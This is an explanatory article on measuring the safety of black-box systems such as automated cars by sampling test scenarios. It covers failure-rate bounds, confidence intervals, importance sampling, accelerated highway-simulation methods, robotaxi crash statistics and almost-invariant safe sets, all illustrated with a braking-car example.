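# Measuring the Safety of Black-Box Systems with Sampled Scenarios

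## Black-box testing with sampled scenarios

Black-box testing means judging a system by running it and watching what it does, without knowledge of its inner workings. Scenario sampling is one way to do this. The tester draws many test situations at random, runs the system in each, and draws conclusions about its safety from the results. Engineers use it to test automated cars, drones, mobile robots and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. They work mostly in computer simulators, because they need many tests and a failed test on a real road can kill someone. Regulators have come to expect simulated tests as part of the evidence. A United Nations regulation on automated driving that UN News (2026) described in June requires manufacturers to show compliance through simulation, track testing and real-world trials.

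*A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021), a short paper from Ohio State University, gave black-box testing with sampled scenarios a general mathematical form. Its method looks for the starting conditions from which a system stays safe, whereas most earlier work either searched for failures or estimated how often they happen.

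### Why a tester may see only the outside

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The second half of that definition matters, because it covers people who own the system and can read every line of its code. White-box methods such as model checking and automated theorem proving work from a mathematical description of the system, and they can prove that no failure exists. They do so by considering every possible execution, which is also why they scale badly. Engineers can verify some properties of a small neural network from its weights. A network with millions or billions of parameters is generally too large for that, and its own makers then have to test it from outside. (Grey-box methods lie in between and use partial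 knowledge of the design.)

Some testers have no access to the code. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on this family of methods mentions outside organisations that evaluate systems for regulators or for risk assessment, and companies that do not want to expose any part of how their product works. Access can be very limited. In one test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the researchers found failures even though they could not read the simulator's state and could influence a run only through the seed of its random-number generator.

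Finding no failures in black-box tests raises confidence that a system is safe but doesn't prove it. Corso and colleagues point out that covering every possibility by sampling could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of runs. According to the Stanford AI Lab, more work was still needed to determine how much confidence a test record without failures justifies.

### A braking car

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A car travels at speed v towards a fixed obstacle at distance d, and from the first moment its software brakes at a constant 5 m/s². A car that decelerates at rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, here v²/10. It therefore stops in time exactly when

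d ≥ v²/10.

At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, and at 20 m/s it needs 40. Suppose the tester draws starting speeds from 0 to 20 m/s and distances from 0 to 100 m, with every combination equally likely. The possible starts form a rectangle of area 20 × 100 = 2,000. The unsafe starts lie under the curve d = v²/10, in a region of area 20³/30, or about 266.7. The share of starts that end in a collision is therefore 266.7/2,000, or about 13.3%.

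The tester does not know the formula or the braking rate, and can only choose a speed and a distance, start the car, and see whether it hits the obstacle. Because the case is so simple, the test results can be compared with the right answer.

### A failure, a rate or a region

The least demanding goal of a test is to find a single failure, which engineers call falsification. Corso and colleagues define it as finding a sequence of disturbances (sensor noise, bad weather, another driver's swerve) that makes the system violate its safety specification. The braking car fails, for example, if it starts at 15 m/s with 21 metres to stop, because it needs 22.5. A more refined search looks for the most likely failure under a probability model of the disturbances. Falsification methods deliberately target dangerous scenarios, so they are quick and useful to an engineer who wants something to fix. But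 finding one crash at 15 m/s doesn't show whether crashes are common or rare.

The failure rate is the probability that a run ends in failure when the scenarios follow a stated distribution. For the braking car under uniform draws, it is 13.3%. Corso and colleagues consider such estimates important for acceptance and certification. They are useful there because an authority can compare them with a threshold. But a failure rate doesn't show the conditions under which a system fails. A second car could have far better brakes but a sensor that cuts out at random, so that it also crashes in 13.3% of runs. Keeping a proper distance prevents crashes in the first car, but no such rule makes the second one safe.

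Weng and colleagues object that neither of the older approaches shows which states are likely to lead to failure. They instead use a region of starting states from which the system stays safe. For the braking car, this region is everything on or above the curve d = v²/10. It also gives the failure rate, which under uniform draws is the share of the rectangle outside the region. The two cars show that the region cannot be worked out from the failure rate alone.

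Safe regions are an old idea in control theory, but engineers have usually computed them from a model. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, classifies falsification and failure-probability estimation as sampling methods, and reachability analysis, which works out the states a system can reach, as a formal method. The same Ohio State group draws the contrast in a longer companion paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021), which explains that backward reachability analysis obtains its safe set by solving an equation that contains the system's dynamics. A black-box tester doesn't have that equation and must approximate the set from runs.

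### The test as a dynamic system

Weng and colleagues describe the tested system and its surroundings together as one dynamic system so that they can reason about runs mathematically. This dynamic system is a rule that turns the state at one time step into the state at the next, and they build it from parts.

The tested system comes first. It has a state s₀, such as its position and velocity, and it takes an action u₀, such as braking. Its next state depends on both and on random disturbances ω₀, for instance a gust of wind:

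s₀(t+1) = f₀(s₀(t), u₀(t); ω₀(t)).

The action comes from a controller π₀, which does not receive the true state of the world. It receives whatever a perception function φ makes of the system's own state and of the state sₛ of everything else:

u₀(t) = π₀(φ(s₀(t), sₛ(t))).

Both φ and π₀ may have their own randomness, such as sensor noise. The system is a black box because the tester knows neither the motion rule f₀ nor the controller π₀.

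Everything else in the test, say the other cars and the pedestrians, follows a motion rule too:

sₛ(t+1) = fₛ(sₛ(t), uₛ(t); ωₛ(t)).

The tester controls the other participants through the test policy πₛ, a rule (possibly a random one) that takes the state of the whole scene and returns their next actions uₛ. The policy can make them behave like ordinary traffic, or it can make one of them pursue the tested car.

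Now put the two states together as s = (s₀, sₛ), substitute the controller and the test policy for the actions, and gather every source of randomness into a single ω. What remains is

s(t+1) = f(s(t); ω(t)).

The tester cannot write down f because it contains the unknown parts, but can evaluate it by putting the simulator in state s, advancing it one step and reading the result. Black-box access means only this ability. The function f also includes the test policy, so replacing a polite driver with a reckless one changes f. Any conclusion is therefore about the tested system combined with a particular test policy.

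In this equation, the next state depends only on the present state and new disturbances. A controller that uses observations from ten seconds ago fits this form only if its memory counts as part of the state, and a black-box tester can neither read nor set that memory.

For the braking car the state is the pair (d, v). The obstacle does nothing, so the test policy is trivial, and there are no disturbances. With a time step of one second, and as long as the speed is at least 5 m/s, each step gives

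v(t+1) = v(t) − 5 and d(t+1) = d(t) − v(t) + 2.5.

A negative d means that the car reached the obstacle before stopping. If the car starts at 21 metres and 10 m/s, its states are (21, 10), (13.5, 5) and (11, 0), and it stops 11 metres short of the obstacle. If it starts at 21 metres and 15 m/s, its states are (21, 15), (8.5, 10), (1, 5) and (−1.5, 0), which is a collision. The quantity d − v²/10 stays constant throughout each sequence (11 in the first, −1.5 in the second), so the outcome depends only on the starting state.

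### Scenarios, runs and failures

A scenario consists of a starting state and a rule for how everything except the tested system behaves. Weng and colleagues use the word for the dynamic system itself and specify the starting state separately, but the components are the same. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines a scenario more loosely as any sequence or combination of situations used to assess the safety requirements.

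Many established test programmes, including the standard ones for driver-assistance features, use a fixed list of scenarios in which the other participants often follow a script whatever the tested car does. Weng and colleagues consider such lists incomplete and "hackable" for advanced systems, because a maker who knows the list can tune the product to it. This is one reason to draw scenarios at random and let the test policy react to the tested car.

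A run is one execution of a scenario, recorded as the sequence of states s(0), s(1), …, s(K). The failure set C contains the unacceptable states, and a run fails if it enters C. For the braking car, C is every state with d below zero. The choice of K can affect whether a run passes. In the second sequence above, the car is still a metre short of the obstacle after two seconds, so a tester who ended the run there would have recorded a pass.

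### The claimed domain and the distributions

Makers limit their safety claims to a specified operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The European Commission's definition includes restrictions of weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules, changed several other definitions but not this one.

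The declared domain is a claim that may be false. Suppose the maker of the braking car declares it safe at any speed up to 20 m/s from 30 metres or more. This is false, because the car needs 40 metres to stop at 20 m/s, but fewer than 1% of the starts in the declared domain end in a collision. A tester who tried fifty of them would probably see no collisions.

In the companion paper, Weng and colleagues separate two tasks. Validation checks whether a given domain is safe, for example whether the car is safe from every following distance above 30 metres. Quantification searches for a safe domain, for example by finding the shortest following distance that is safe at all speeds. For the braking car, that distance is 40 metres. This gives a simple rule, but it admits only 60% of the starts when nearly 87% are safe.

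To sample from a domain, the tester also has to choose a test distribution, which sets how likely each scenario is to be drawn. This may differ from the operating distribution, which is the one the system meets in use. Nobody knows the operating distribution exactly, but Corso and colleagues describe models of it that engineers build from expert knowledge or recorded data. Uniform sampling makes a start 5 metres from a wall at full speed as likely as any other start, which is not the case on real streets. A tester who sampled only speeds below 10 m/s would find a failure rate of 3.3% for the same car.

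In its rules, the European Commission distinguishes nominal scenarios, which are foreseeable and uncritical situations in normal operation, from critical ones, which include unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability. Scenarios sampled to imitate real use will be almost entirely nominal.

### Independent draws

Most of the statistics behind scenario sampling requires the starts to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Starts are identically distributed if they all come from the same distribution, and independent if the outcome of one draw does not change the probabilities for the next. With independent uniform draws, the chance that two braking tests both pass is 0.867 × 0.867, or about 75%. If the tester instead makes the second start by slightly changing the first, the two tests nearly always have the same result, and the chance that both pass stays close to 87%.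 The second test then adds almost no information, even though the tester may record two passes in both cases.

Choosing each start based on the last result, as a falsification search does, makes the tests dependent. So does counting every state within a run as a separate test, because each state depends on the one before it. A hundred runs of fifty steps produce 5,000 states but only a hundred independent starts. Weng and colleagues note that the later states need not be i.i.d. for their guarantees to hold, because the guarantees depend on the number of starts.

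### What the method takes for granted

Weng and colleagues limit the letter to simulators and closed proving grounds, where their assumptions are reasonable. One assumption is that the tester can begin a run from any state. The companion paper states this explicitly and adds that the tester can execute as many runs as needed. Weng and colleagues concede that neither assumption is strictly true of real-world tests. A simulator can start a run with the car 5 metres from a wall at 20 m/s as easily as from any other state, but on a track someone has to get the car to that position and speed first.

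The tester must also control every participant that the domain specifies and observe every state of interest. Anything the domain leaves out counts as disturbance. Which factors these are depends on the equipment. A simulator lets the tester set tyre friction exactly, while on a real road friction is usually one more source of uncertainty. If the braking car's road were sometimes wet and the tester could not measure this, the same d and v would sometimes end in a stop and sometimes in a crash, so no sharp curve would separate safe starts from unsafe ones. The simulator must also resemble the world closely enough for its results to apply there. Whether it does is an engineering question that no number of simulated runs can answer. The UN regulation therefore requires virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria, according to UN News.

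Finally, the system must stay the same throughout testing. If the maker installs new software halfway through a thousand runs, the tester has only five hundred runs of each of two different systems. A system that keeps learning during testing also violates this assumption, even if the maker never updates it.

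## Estimating and bounding the failure rate

A system can pass every run in a test by chance even if its failure rate is above zero. If the runs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the probability of this is easy to calculate for any given failure rate.

### A record without failures

Let r be the failure rate. A single run passes with probability 1 − r, and N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − r)^N. If the failure rate is at least ε, then

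P(all N runs pass) ≤ (1 − ε)^N.

The tester wants this probability to be no larger than β, the accepted chance of passing a system that fails too often. Taking logarithms of (1 − ε)^N ≤ β gives N ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln β. Because ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it turns the inequality round:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

| Failure rate to rule out (ε) | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
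| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Weng and colleagues use the same formula in their companion paper, and the example of 4,603 runs is theirs. For a small tolerance ε, the number of runs is close to 3/ε at 95% confidence and 4.6/ε at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes about half as many runs again, while making the tolerance ten times smaller takes about ten times as many. The number of runs depends only on the tolerance and the confidence level, so testing a car among fifty others takes as many runs as testing one on an empty street, although each run in traffic takes more computing.

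In the domain that the braking car's maker wrongly declared safe, 0.93% of starts end in a collision. The probability that fifty random starts all pass is therefore 0.9907^50, or about 63%. A tester needs 491 random starts to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one collision.

99% confidence means that a tester who applies the rule to many systems with failure rates of 0.001 or more will wrongly pass at most 1% of them. It doesn't mean that a system that passed has a 99% probability of being safe. That probability also depends on how many of the tested systems are unsafe, and if all of them are, every pass is a mistake. Allowing repeated attempts also makes an unsafe system more likely to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly 0.001 has nearly a 10% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

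The rule also often rejects systems that meet the tolerance. A system with a failure rate of 0.0005, half the tolerance, has only a 10% chance of completing 4,603 runs without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, a system needs a failure rate of about one-ninetieth of the tolerance.

### When some runs fail

After a failure the formula no longer applies, and the tester can't rescue it by discarding the failed run or restarting the count. What replaces it is an exact interval that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. With k failures in N runs, the upper limit r_U is the solution of

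Σ C(N, i) · r_U^i · (1 − r_U)^(N−i) = β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail. The left side is the probability of k or fewer failures when the failure rate is r_U. At any higher rate, so few failures would be even less likely. For k = 0 the sum shrinks to (1 − r_U)^N = β, which is the zero-failure bound again.

One failure in 4,603 runs raises the 99% upper limit on the failure rate from 0.001 to about 0.00144. To allow one failure and keep the limit at 0.001, a tester needs about 6,640 runs. The tester must choose this plan before testing, because extending the test only after seeing a failure gives a bad system an extra chance to pass.

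For an interval with two ends, the tester assigns β/2 to each end. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more failures would have probability β/2. If 13 of 100 uniform starts of the braking car end in a collision, the 95% interval runs from 7.1% to 21.2%, which contains the true rate of 13.3%. With 133 collisions in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to roughly 11% to 16%.

The interval is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than the usual bell-curve approximation. That approximation is poor when failures are few, and with no failures it gives an interval of zero width. The exact interval is somewhat conservative because the number of failures is a whole number. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often.

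Both calculations assume that every run fails with the same probability r. This holds only for one distribution of scenarios and one version of the system, so a bound from testing may not hold in use or after an update. If the maker installs new software after 2,000 of the 4,603 runs and no run fails, the new version's 2,603 passes rule out, at 99% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.0018. An engineer may have good reason to think the update made nothing worse, but that reason comes from knowledge of the update, not from the runs.

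### From runs to miles

Road tests are measured in miles rather than separate runs. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in m miles is e^(−λm), and ruling out a rate of λ at 95% confidence takes about 3/λ miles without a crash. American drivers cause very roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet of automated cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse.

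Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this kind of calculation well known in 2016. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) quotes their conclusion that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of miles and in some cases hundreds of billions. More demanding aims require more miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take nearly 10 billion miles at the rate above. If a car causes 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, distinguishing that difference from chance requires about a thousand deaths, or 100 billion miles.

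One fleet has now come close to the lower figure. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rates were 0.29 against 1.61 for crashes with an airbag deployment, and 0.01 against 0.21 for crashes with a serious injury or a death. The published difference implies that Waymo had about three of these most serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because the count is so small, the exact 95% interval is wide, from about 0.002 to 0.032 crashes per million miles, but its upper end is still less than a sixth of the human rate.

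Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because they are so rare that it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Even 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would only rule out, at 95% confidence, fatal crash rates above 1.1 per 100 million miles.

These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the data, and the crashes come from reports it must file with the federal regulator. The human rates come from police records, which the company adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human rates also exclude freeways, and the injury rate includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. The figures pool all software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each. They describe an average over many versions, with most weight on recent ones. The company uses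 a separate procedure to judge whether a new release is ready.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has compared the same fleet with human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The fleet had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so the fleet's rate was 68% lower, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute counted crashes that an ordinary person would probably report to the police, including many without injuries, so its 68% is not directly comparable with the company's percentages. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the fleet's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall figure therefore depends on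 what share of its miles the fleet drives in each city. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because no other company has to disclose its driverless mileage.

### The cost of estimating a rare failure

A bound is enough for a tester who only has to show that a rate is low. A tester who wants to compare two systems, or to see whether an update helped, needs an estimate. The simplest is the share of runs that fail, k/N, which statisticians call the Monte Carlo estimate. Its standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)/N). For a rare failure the absolute error is always tiny, so the useful measure is the error relative to r:

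relative standard deviation = √((1 − r)/(N·r)).

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side. For a relative error of 10%, the tester sets 1.96 · √((1 − r)/(N·r)) = 0.1 and solves for N:

N = 384 · (1 − r)/r, approximately.

Estimating a failure rate of r = 1/10,000 to within 10% takes about 3.84 million runs, whereas 29,956 runs without a failure are enough to rule out that rate. At one second per run, the 3.84 million runs would take a single machine 44 days. They contain 384 failures on average, and the precision depends on the number of failures. Estimating any rare failure rate to within 10% takes about 384 failures, so rarer failures require more runs.

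### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x under the operating distribution, or the tester's best model of it, and q(x) its probability under the test distribution. The tester draws x₁, …, x_N from q and computes

r̂ = (1/N) · Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. A failure in a scenario that the tester draws a hundred times too often counts for a hundredth. The weight p/q contains only the probabilities of the scenario, so the tester can compute it without knowing anything about the inside of the system.

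The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over all possible tests is the true rate. For a single draw from q, the expected value is

Σ q(x) · F(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) · F(x) = r.

The q in the weight cancels the q of the sampling. This works only if the test distribution q(x) is above zero wherever a failure can occur under p, the distribution in use.

The variance of the estimate is

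Var(r̂) = (1/N) · [Σ F(x) · p(x)²/q(x) − r²].

With q = p, the variance of the estimate reduces to the Monte Carlo value r(1 − r)/N. It falls when q puts more probability on failures, and it grows when some failure has a small q compared with its p, because that failure is rarely sampled but has a large weight when it is. O'Kelly and colleagues explain that the perfect choice is q(x) = p(x)/r for scenarios that fail and zero for all others. Every run would then fail with weight r, so a single run would give the exact failure rate. But the tester would already have to know r and every failing scenario to construct this distribution, so practical methods try to approximate it.

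Suppose that in real traffic one start in a thousand puts the braking car in a zone of short distances, that a tenth of the starts in this zone end in a collision, and that no other starts do. The failure rate is then 0.0001. If the tester draws half of the starts from the zone, these starts occur 500 times as often as in traffic, so each collision has a weight of 0.002. One run in twenty ends in a collision, and the estimate averages 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, which matches the true rate. By the variance formula, about 7,300 of these runs give the same precision as 3.84 million ordinary runs.

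### Failures outside the sampled region

Suppose low sun also sometimes blinds the same car's camera at long distances, causing a collision in another 2 in 10,000 starts. The true failure rate is now 0.0003. A tester convinced that only short distances are dangerous may draw every start from the short-distance zone. After about 3,500 runs, the estimate is 0.0001, a third of the true rate, with a stated error of 10%. The tester can't detect the mistake from these results, and more runs only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

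Drawing half of the starts from outside the zone makes the estimate unbiased again, but almost no individual test comes within 10% of the true rate. A test of 7,300 runs contains on average 0.73 collisions caused by the sun, and has a 48% chance of containing none. The tester then reports 0.0001 with a narrow interval, just as before. If the test contains one, that collision has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of the others, and raises the estimate to about 0.00037.

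The computed standard error is unreliable here because the tester estimates it from the same runs as the failure rate. If no run fails, both are zero. Many testers nevertheless stop when the relative half-width (half the width of the confidence interval, divided by the estimate) falls below a chosen threshold. Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024) point out in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* that a small half-width is necessary for a good estimate but not sufficient. They add that the number of runs a test needs depends on the variance, which nobody can work out beforehand without knowing the system.

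Defensive importance sampling is a partial safeguard that draws a fixed share α of the scenarios from p itself, so no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.5 the limit is 2, the same as the weight that caused the problem in the example. This prevents an undersampled failure from having a very large weight, but the tester still has to run enough scenarios to sample it.

### Accelerated tests of automated cars

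O'Kelly and colleagues applied importance sampling to a complete driving system in a photorealistic simulator. They reconstructed about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, and put the car under test on it with five other vehicles. They trained neural networks to drive the other vehicles by imitating drivers in public recordings of highway traffic, and used a distribution of these networks so that the simulated drivers differed. They also randomized the starting positions, headings and speeds. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run, and estimated the probability that it falls below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds.

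The search for a good test distribution used the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds. In each round, the computer draws scenarios from the current distribution, picks out the most dangerous 1%, and shifts the distribution towards them. In the learned distributions, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and the vehicles behind it drove about 20% faster.

For a car that steered mainly by laser scanner, the method produced 3 to 10 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary sampling and reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16. For a camera-based system, it produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs. The net gain is smaller than these factors suggest, because the comparison for the laser-scanner car uses 100,000 runs of each kind but leaves out the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) in which the method learned the distribution. A tester who used that distribution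 only once would do better with 600,000 ordinary runs, unless the method reduced the variance by more than a factor of six.

At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, the method estimated a probability of 0.00108, with a standard error of about 0.0001, while 1.3 million ordinary runs gave 0.00133. The method's estimate is lower by about 2.5 standard errors. A test distribution that undersamples some of the dangerous scenarios would produce such a shortfall, but one comparison can't prove that this is the cause.

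Roughly 500 quantities varied in that experiment, and importance sampling works poorly when many quantities vary. The weight of a run is the product of one factor for each altered choice, so the variation in the factors multiplies too. If changing the distribution of one manoeuvre raises the average squared weight by 10%, then changing two independent manoeuvres in this way raises it by 21%, and changing a hundred raises it about 14,000-fold.

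Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, got round this by changing very few choices. Most crashes involve one or two vehicles for a short time, so they left nearly all simulated traffic alone and altered one vehicle at selected moments. Their method, the Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment (NADE), starts from a model of ordinary highway traffic that they built from recorded driving in Michigan. Every second, each simulated vehicle picks one of 33 manoeuvres (two lane changes and 31 levels of acceleration) with the frequencies that the recordings show for its situation. NADE adds four steps:

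1. For each possible manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle, the computer estimates the probability that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. Since that car is a black box, the estimate comes from a surrogate, a standard model of driving that stands in for it.
2. It multiplies this probability by the natural frequency of the manoeuvre. The product, which the researchers call criticality, is high for manoeuvres that are both dangerous and reasonably common.
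3. It selects the vehicle with the highest criticality, provided that this exceeds a threshold. With probability α the vehicle chooses its manoeuvre as in normal traffic, and otherwise in proportion to criticality.
4. It multiplies the weight of the run by the ratio of the natural probability of the chosen manoeuvre to its altered probability. For all other vehicles the ratio is 1.

In each mile of driving, the program altered 5 or 6 of the more than 350 manoeuvres made near the tested car, or less than 2%.

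Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars, one driving by fixed rules and one trained by reinforcement learning, in runs of 400 metres. In ordinary simulated traffic, the rule-based car crashed once in 513,000 miles and the trained car once in 1.54 million. Estimating the rule-based car's crash rate to a relative half-width of 0.3 took 43.9 million ordinary runs or 87,400 runs in NADE, about 500 times fewer. For the trained car, it took 141 million ordinary runs or 23,200 in NADE, about 6,000 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also sorted the trained car's crashes into five types, and the weighted rate of each type matched its rate in ordinary traffic to within the precision of the test.

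The trained car crashed in 4.6% of its runs in NADE, nearly 300,000 times as often as in ordinary traffic. This increase is much larger than the factor of 6,000 because the crashes had very unequal weights, which offset much of the gain. The saving in runs also depended on α. When the researchers repeated the tests ten times for each of three values of α, the trained car needed an average of 2,270 to 9,400 runs, depending on the value, or factors between 15,000 and 62,000. For the rule-based car, the factors were between about 240 and 390. The published speed-ups are therefore rough. Later trials of NADE on a single car also gave varying failure rates.

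A large speedup also depends partly on how safe the car is. The number of ordinary runs needed grows in proportion to 1/r, so the same method shows a larger speedup on a safer system. This matters when interpreting the claim by *TeraSim* (2025), a simulation platform that includes NADE, to estimate collision rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Its version of NADE uses reinforcement learning to adjust how often dangerous behaviour occurs as the traffic around the tested car changes.

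*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) builds a driving test for automated cars on NADE, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes the method in more detail. Both follow the 2021 method in letting one vehicle at a time depart from natural behaviour and in sampling its manoeuvres from a mixture of natural frequencies and criticality. The mixture limits the error in the estimate when the surrogate model predicts the tested car's behaviour poorly.

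Mixing in natural behaviour can't correct errors in the traffic model. The weights make the result unbiased with respect to simulated traffic. A manoeuvre that never occurs in the recordings has a natural frequency of zero, so it never occurs in NADE either. The 2021 recordings covered highway driving at 20 to 40 m/s on dry roads in daylight. Feng and colleagues checked their traffic model by comparing speeds and distances between vehicles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also compares simulated crash rates and crash types with real ones, which is a more relevant check for a model meant to predict crashes.

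## Almost-safe sets and what their guarantee says

Weng and colleagues look for a safe region that the system doesn't leave. If the region contains no failure states, a system that starts inside it never fails.

### Sets that the system never leaves

A set Σ of states is forward invariant if the system never leaves it once it is inside. For a system without disturbances, it is enough to check one time step:

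f(s) ∈ Σ for every state s in Σ.

If every state in Σ leads to a state in Σ, a system that starts in Σ stays there forever. A claim about all future time therefore reduces to a claim about a single step, which is useful because test runs are finite.

The safe region of the braking car, d ≥ v²/10, has this property because d − v²/10 stays constant while the car brakes. A car that starts braking in the region therefore remains in it until it stops.

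Invariance alone doesn't make a set safe. The starts below the curve, together with the collisions they lead to, also form a forward invariant set, because a car that is too close to stop remains too close. Weng and colleagues remark in their companion paper that a set of inevitable collisions can be invariant. Their definition in the letter therefore requires that Σ contain no failure states.

A set that contains only safe starts may also fail to be invariant. The braking car can stop from any speed up to 20 m/s if it has at least 40 metres, but a car that starts at 40 metres and 20 m/s is only 22.5 metres from the obstacle one second later. About 12.8% of the starts at 40 metres or more leave that set within the first second, so an invariance test would reject the set even though none of those starts ends in a collision. The set of all safe starts is invariant, because a run from a safe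 start can't pass through a state that leads to a failure.

When there are disturbances, a set is robustly forward invariant if a system that starts in the set stays in it whatever disturbance occurs. Suppose the car's deceleration can vary between 4 and 5 m/s² from one second to the next. The safe region shrinks to d ≥ v²/8, because the car might brake at 4 m/s² all the way, however rarely that happens. If the brakes could fail completely, even once in a billion seconds, the robustly safe region would contain only cars that are already standing still.

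The companion paper treats the other road users in the same way. Control engineers usually call a set "controlled invariant" if some action keeps the system inside it, because they choose the action. In a safety test the other drivers choose, so Weng and colleagues require the system to stay inside for every permitted action.

### Allowing a small share of exits

Sampled runs can't prove that a black-box system never leaves a set. Wang and Jungers (2019), in *Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems*, replaced exact invariance with a weaker property that a sample can support. They considered systems without disturbances that have to stay in a permitted set X. A subset Z of X is ε-almost invariant if

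P(x ∈ Z and f(x) ∉ Z) ≤ ε,

where x is a uniform random draw from X. The probability refers to all of X, including the part outside Z, so a small set can meet the condition while much of it leaks. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, who use a similar definition, make the conversion explicit: if the exits make up a share α of X, they make up α/P(Z) of Z. For the braking car, the starts that leave the 40-metre set in one second make up 7.7% of the rectangle, and the set fills 60% of it, which gives the 12.8% above. With ε = 0.001, a set that fills 1% of X may lose a tenth of its states in a single step, and a set that fills less than 0.1% qualifies automatically.

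To find a large set of this kind, Wang and Jungers look at how long runs stay in X. Let O_k be the set of starts from which the system stays in X for at least k steps. These sets shrink as k grows, and their limit O_∞ contains the starts from which the system never leaves. The states that leave O_k in one step are exactly the starts that stay in X for k steps and leave it at step k + 1. Their probability is

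S(k) = P(O_k) − P(O_{k+1}),

and O_k is ε-almost invariant when S(k) ≤ ε. For the braking car, leaving X means hitting the obstacle, and every run is over after four seconds:

| Second in which the car hits the obstacle | Share of all starts |
|---|---|
| First | 7.71% |
| Second | 3.96% |
| Third | 1.46% |
| Fourth | 0.21% |

The shares add up to the 13.3% failure rate. The set O₄ is the true safe region, while O₃ still contains the 0.21% of starts that collide in the fourth second.

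### Two ways to choose the horizon

The tester doesn't know this table and has to choose k from the runs. The simplest rule is to stop at the first step in which none of the remaining sampled runs leaves X. Wang and Jungers prove that the k chosen in this way satisfies

P(S(k) ≥ ε) ≤ (1/ε)(1 − ε)^N.

In the proof, call a horizon k bad if S(k) ≥ ε. The rule can stop at a particular bad k only if all N starts miss the region between O_k and O_{k+1}, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. Because the rule could stop at any bad k, the proof adds the probabilities for all of them. The regions don't overlap and each has probability at least ε, so there are at most 1/ε bad horizons.

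The factor 1/ε appears because the tester uses the data to choose the horizon. With ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the tester needs 9,899 starts, compared with 2,995 for a horizon fixed in advance. The braking car shows why extra starts are necessary. With a hundred starts, there is about a 23% chance that none collides in the third second, and the rule then usually selects O₂ even though 1.46% of all starts leave it in the next step.

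Wang and Jungers remove the factor by using a different rule, based on the last step t* at which any sampled run leaves X. The probability that a start stays for k steps but leaves later is P(O_k) − P(O_∞), which falls towards zero as k grows. Let k′ be the largest k for which this probability is at least ε. If any sampled start lies in O_{k′} but not in O_∞, its run leaves after step k′, so t* is larger than k′ and the probability for k = t* is below ε. The rule can fail only if all N starts miss this region. Because the region doesn't depend on the sample, the probability of missing it is at most (1 − ε)^N, so 2,995 starts are again enough.

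The second rule also gives a stronger conclusion than the first, because it limits the starts that leave at any later time, not just at the next step. But the tester must know which of the sampled runs never leave X. This is easy for the braking car, since a stopped car stays where it is. In general, nobody can tell from a finite run whether the system will ever leave X if it hasn't left already.

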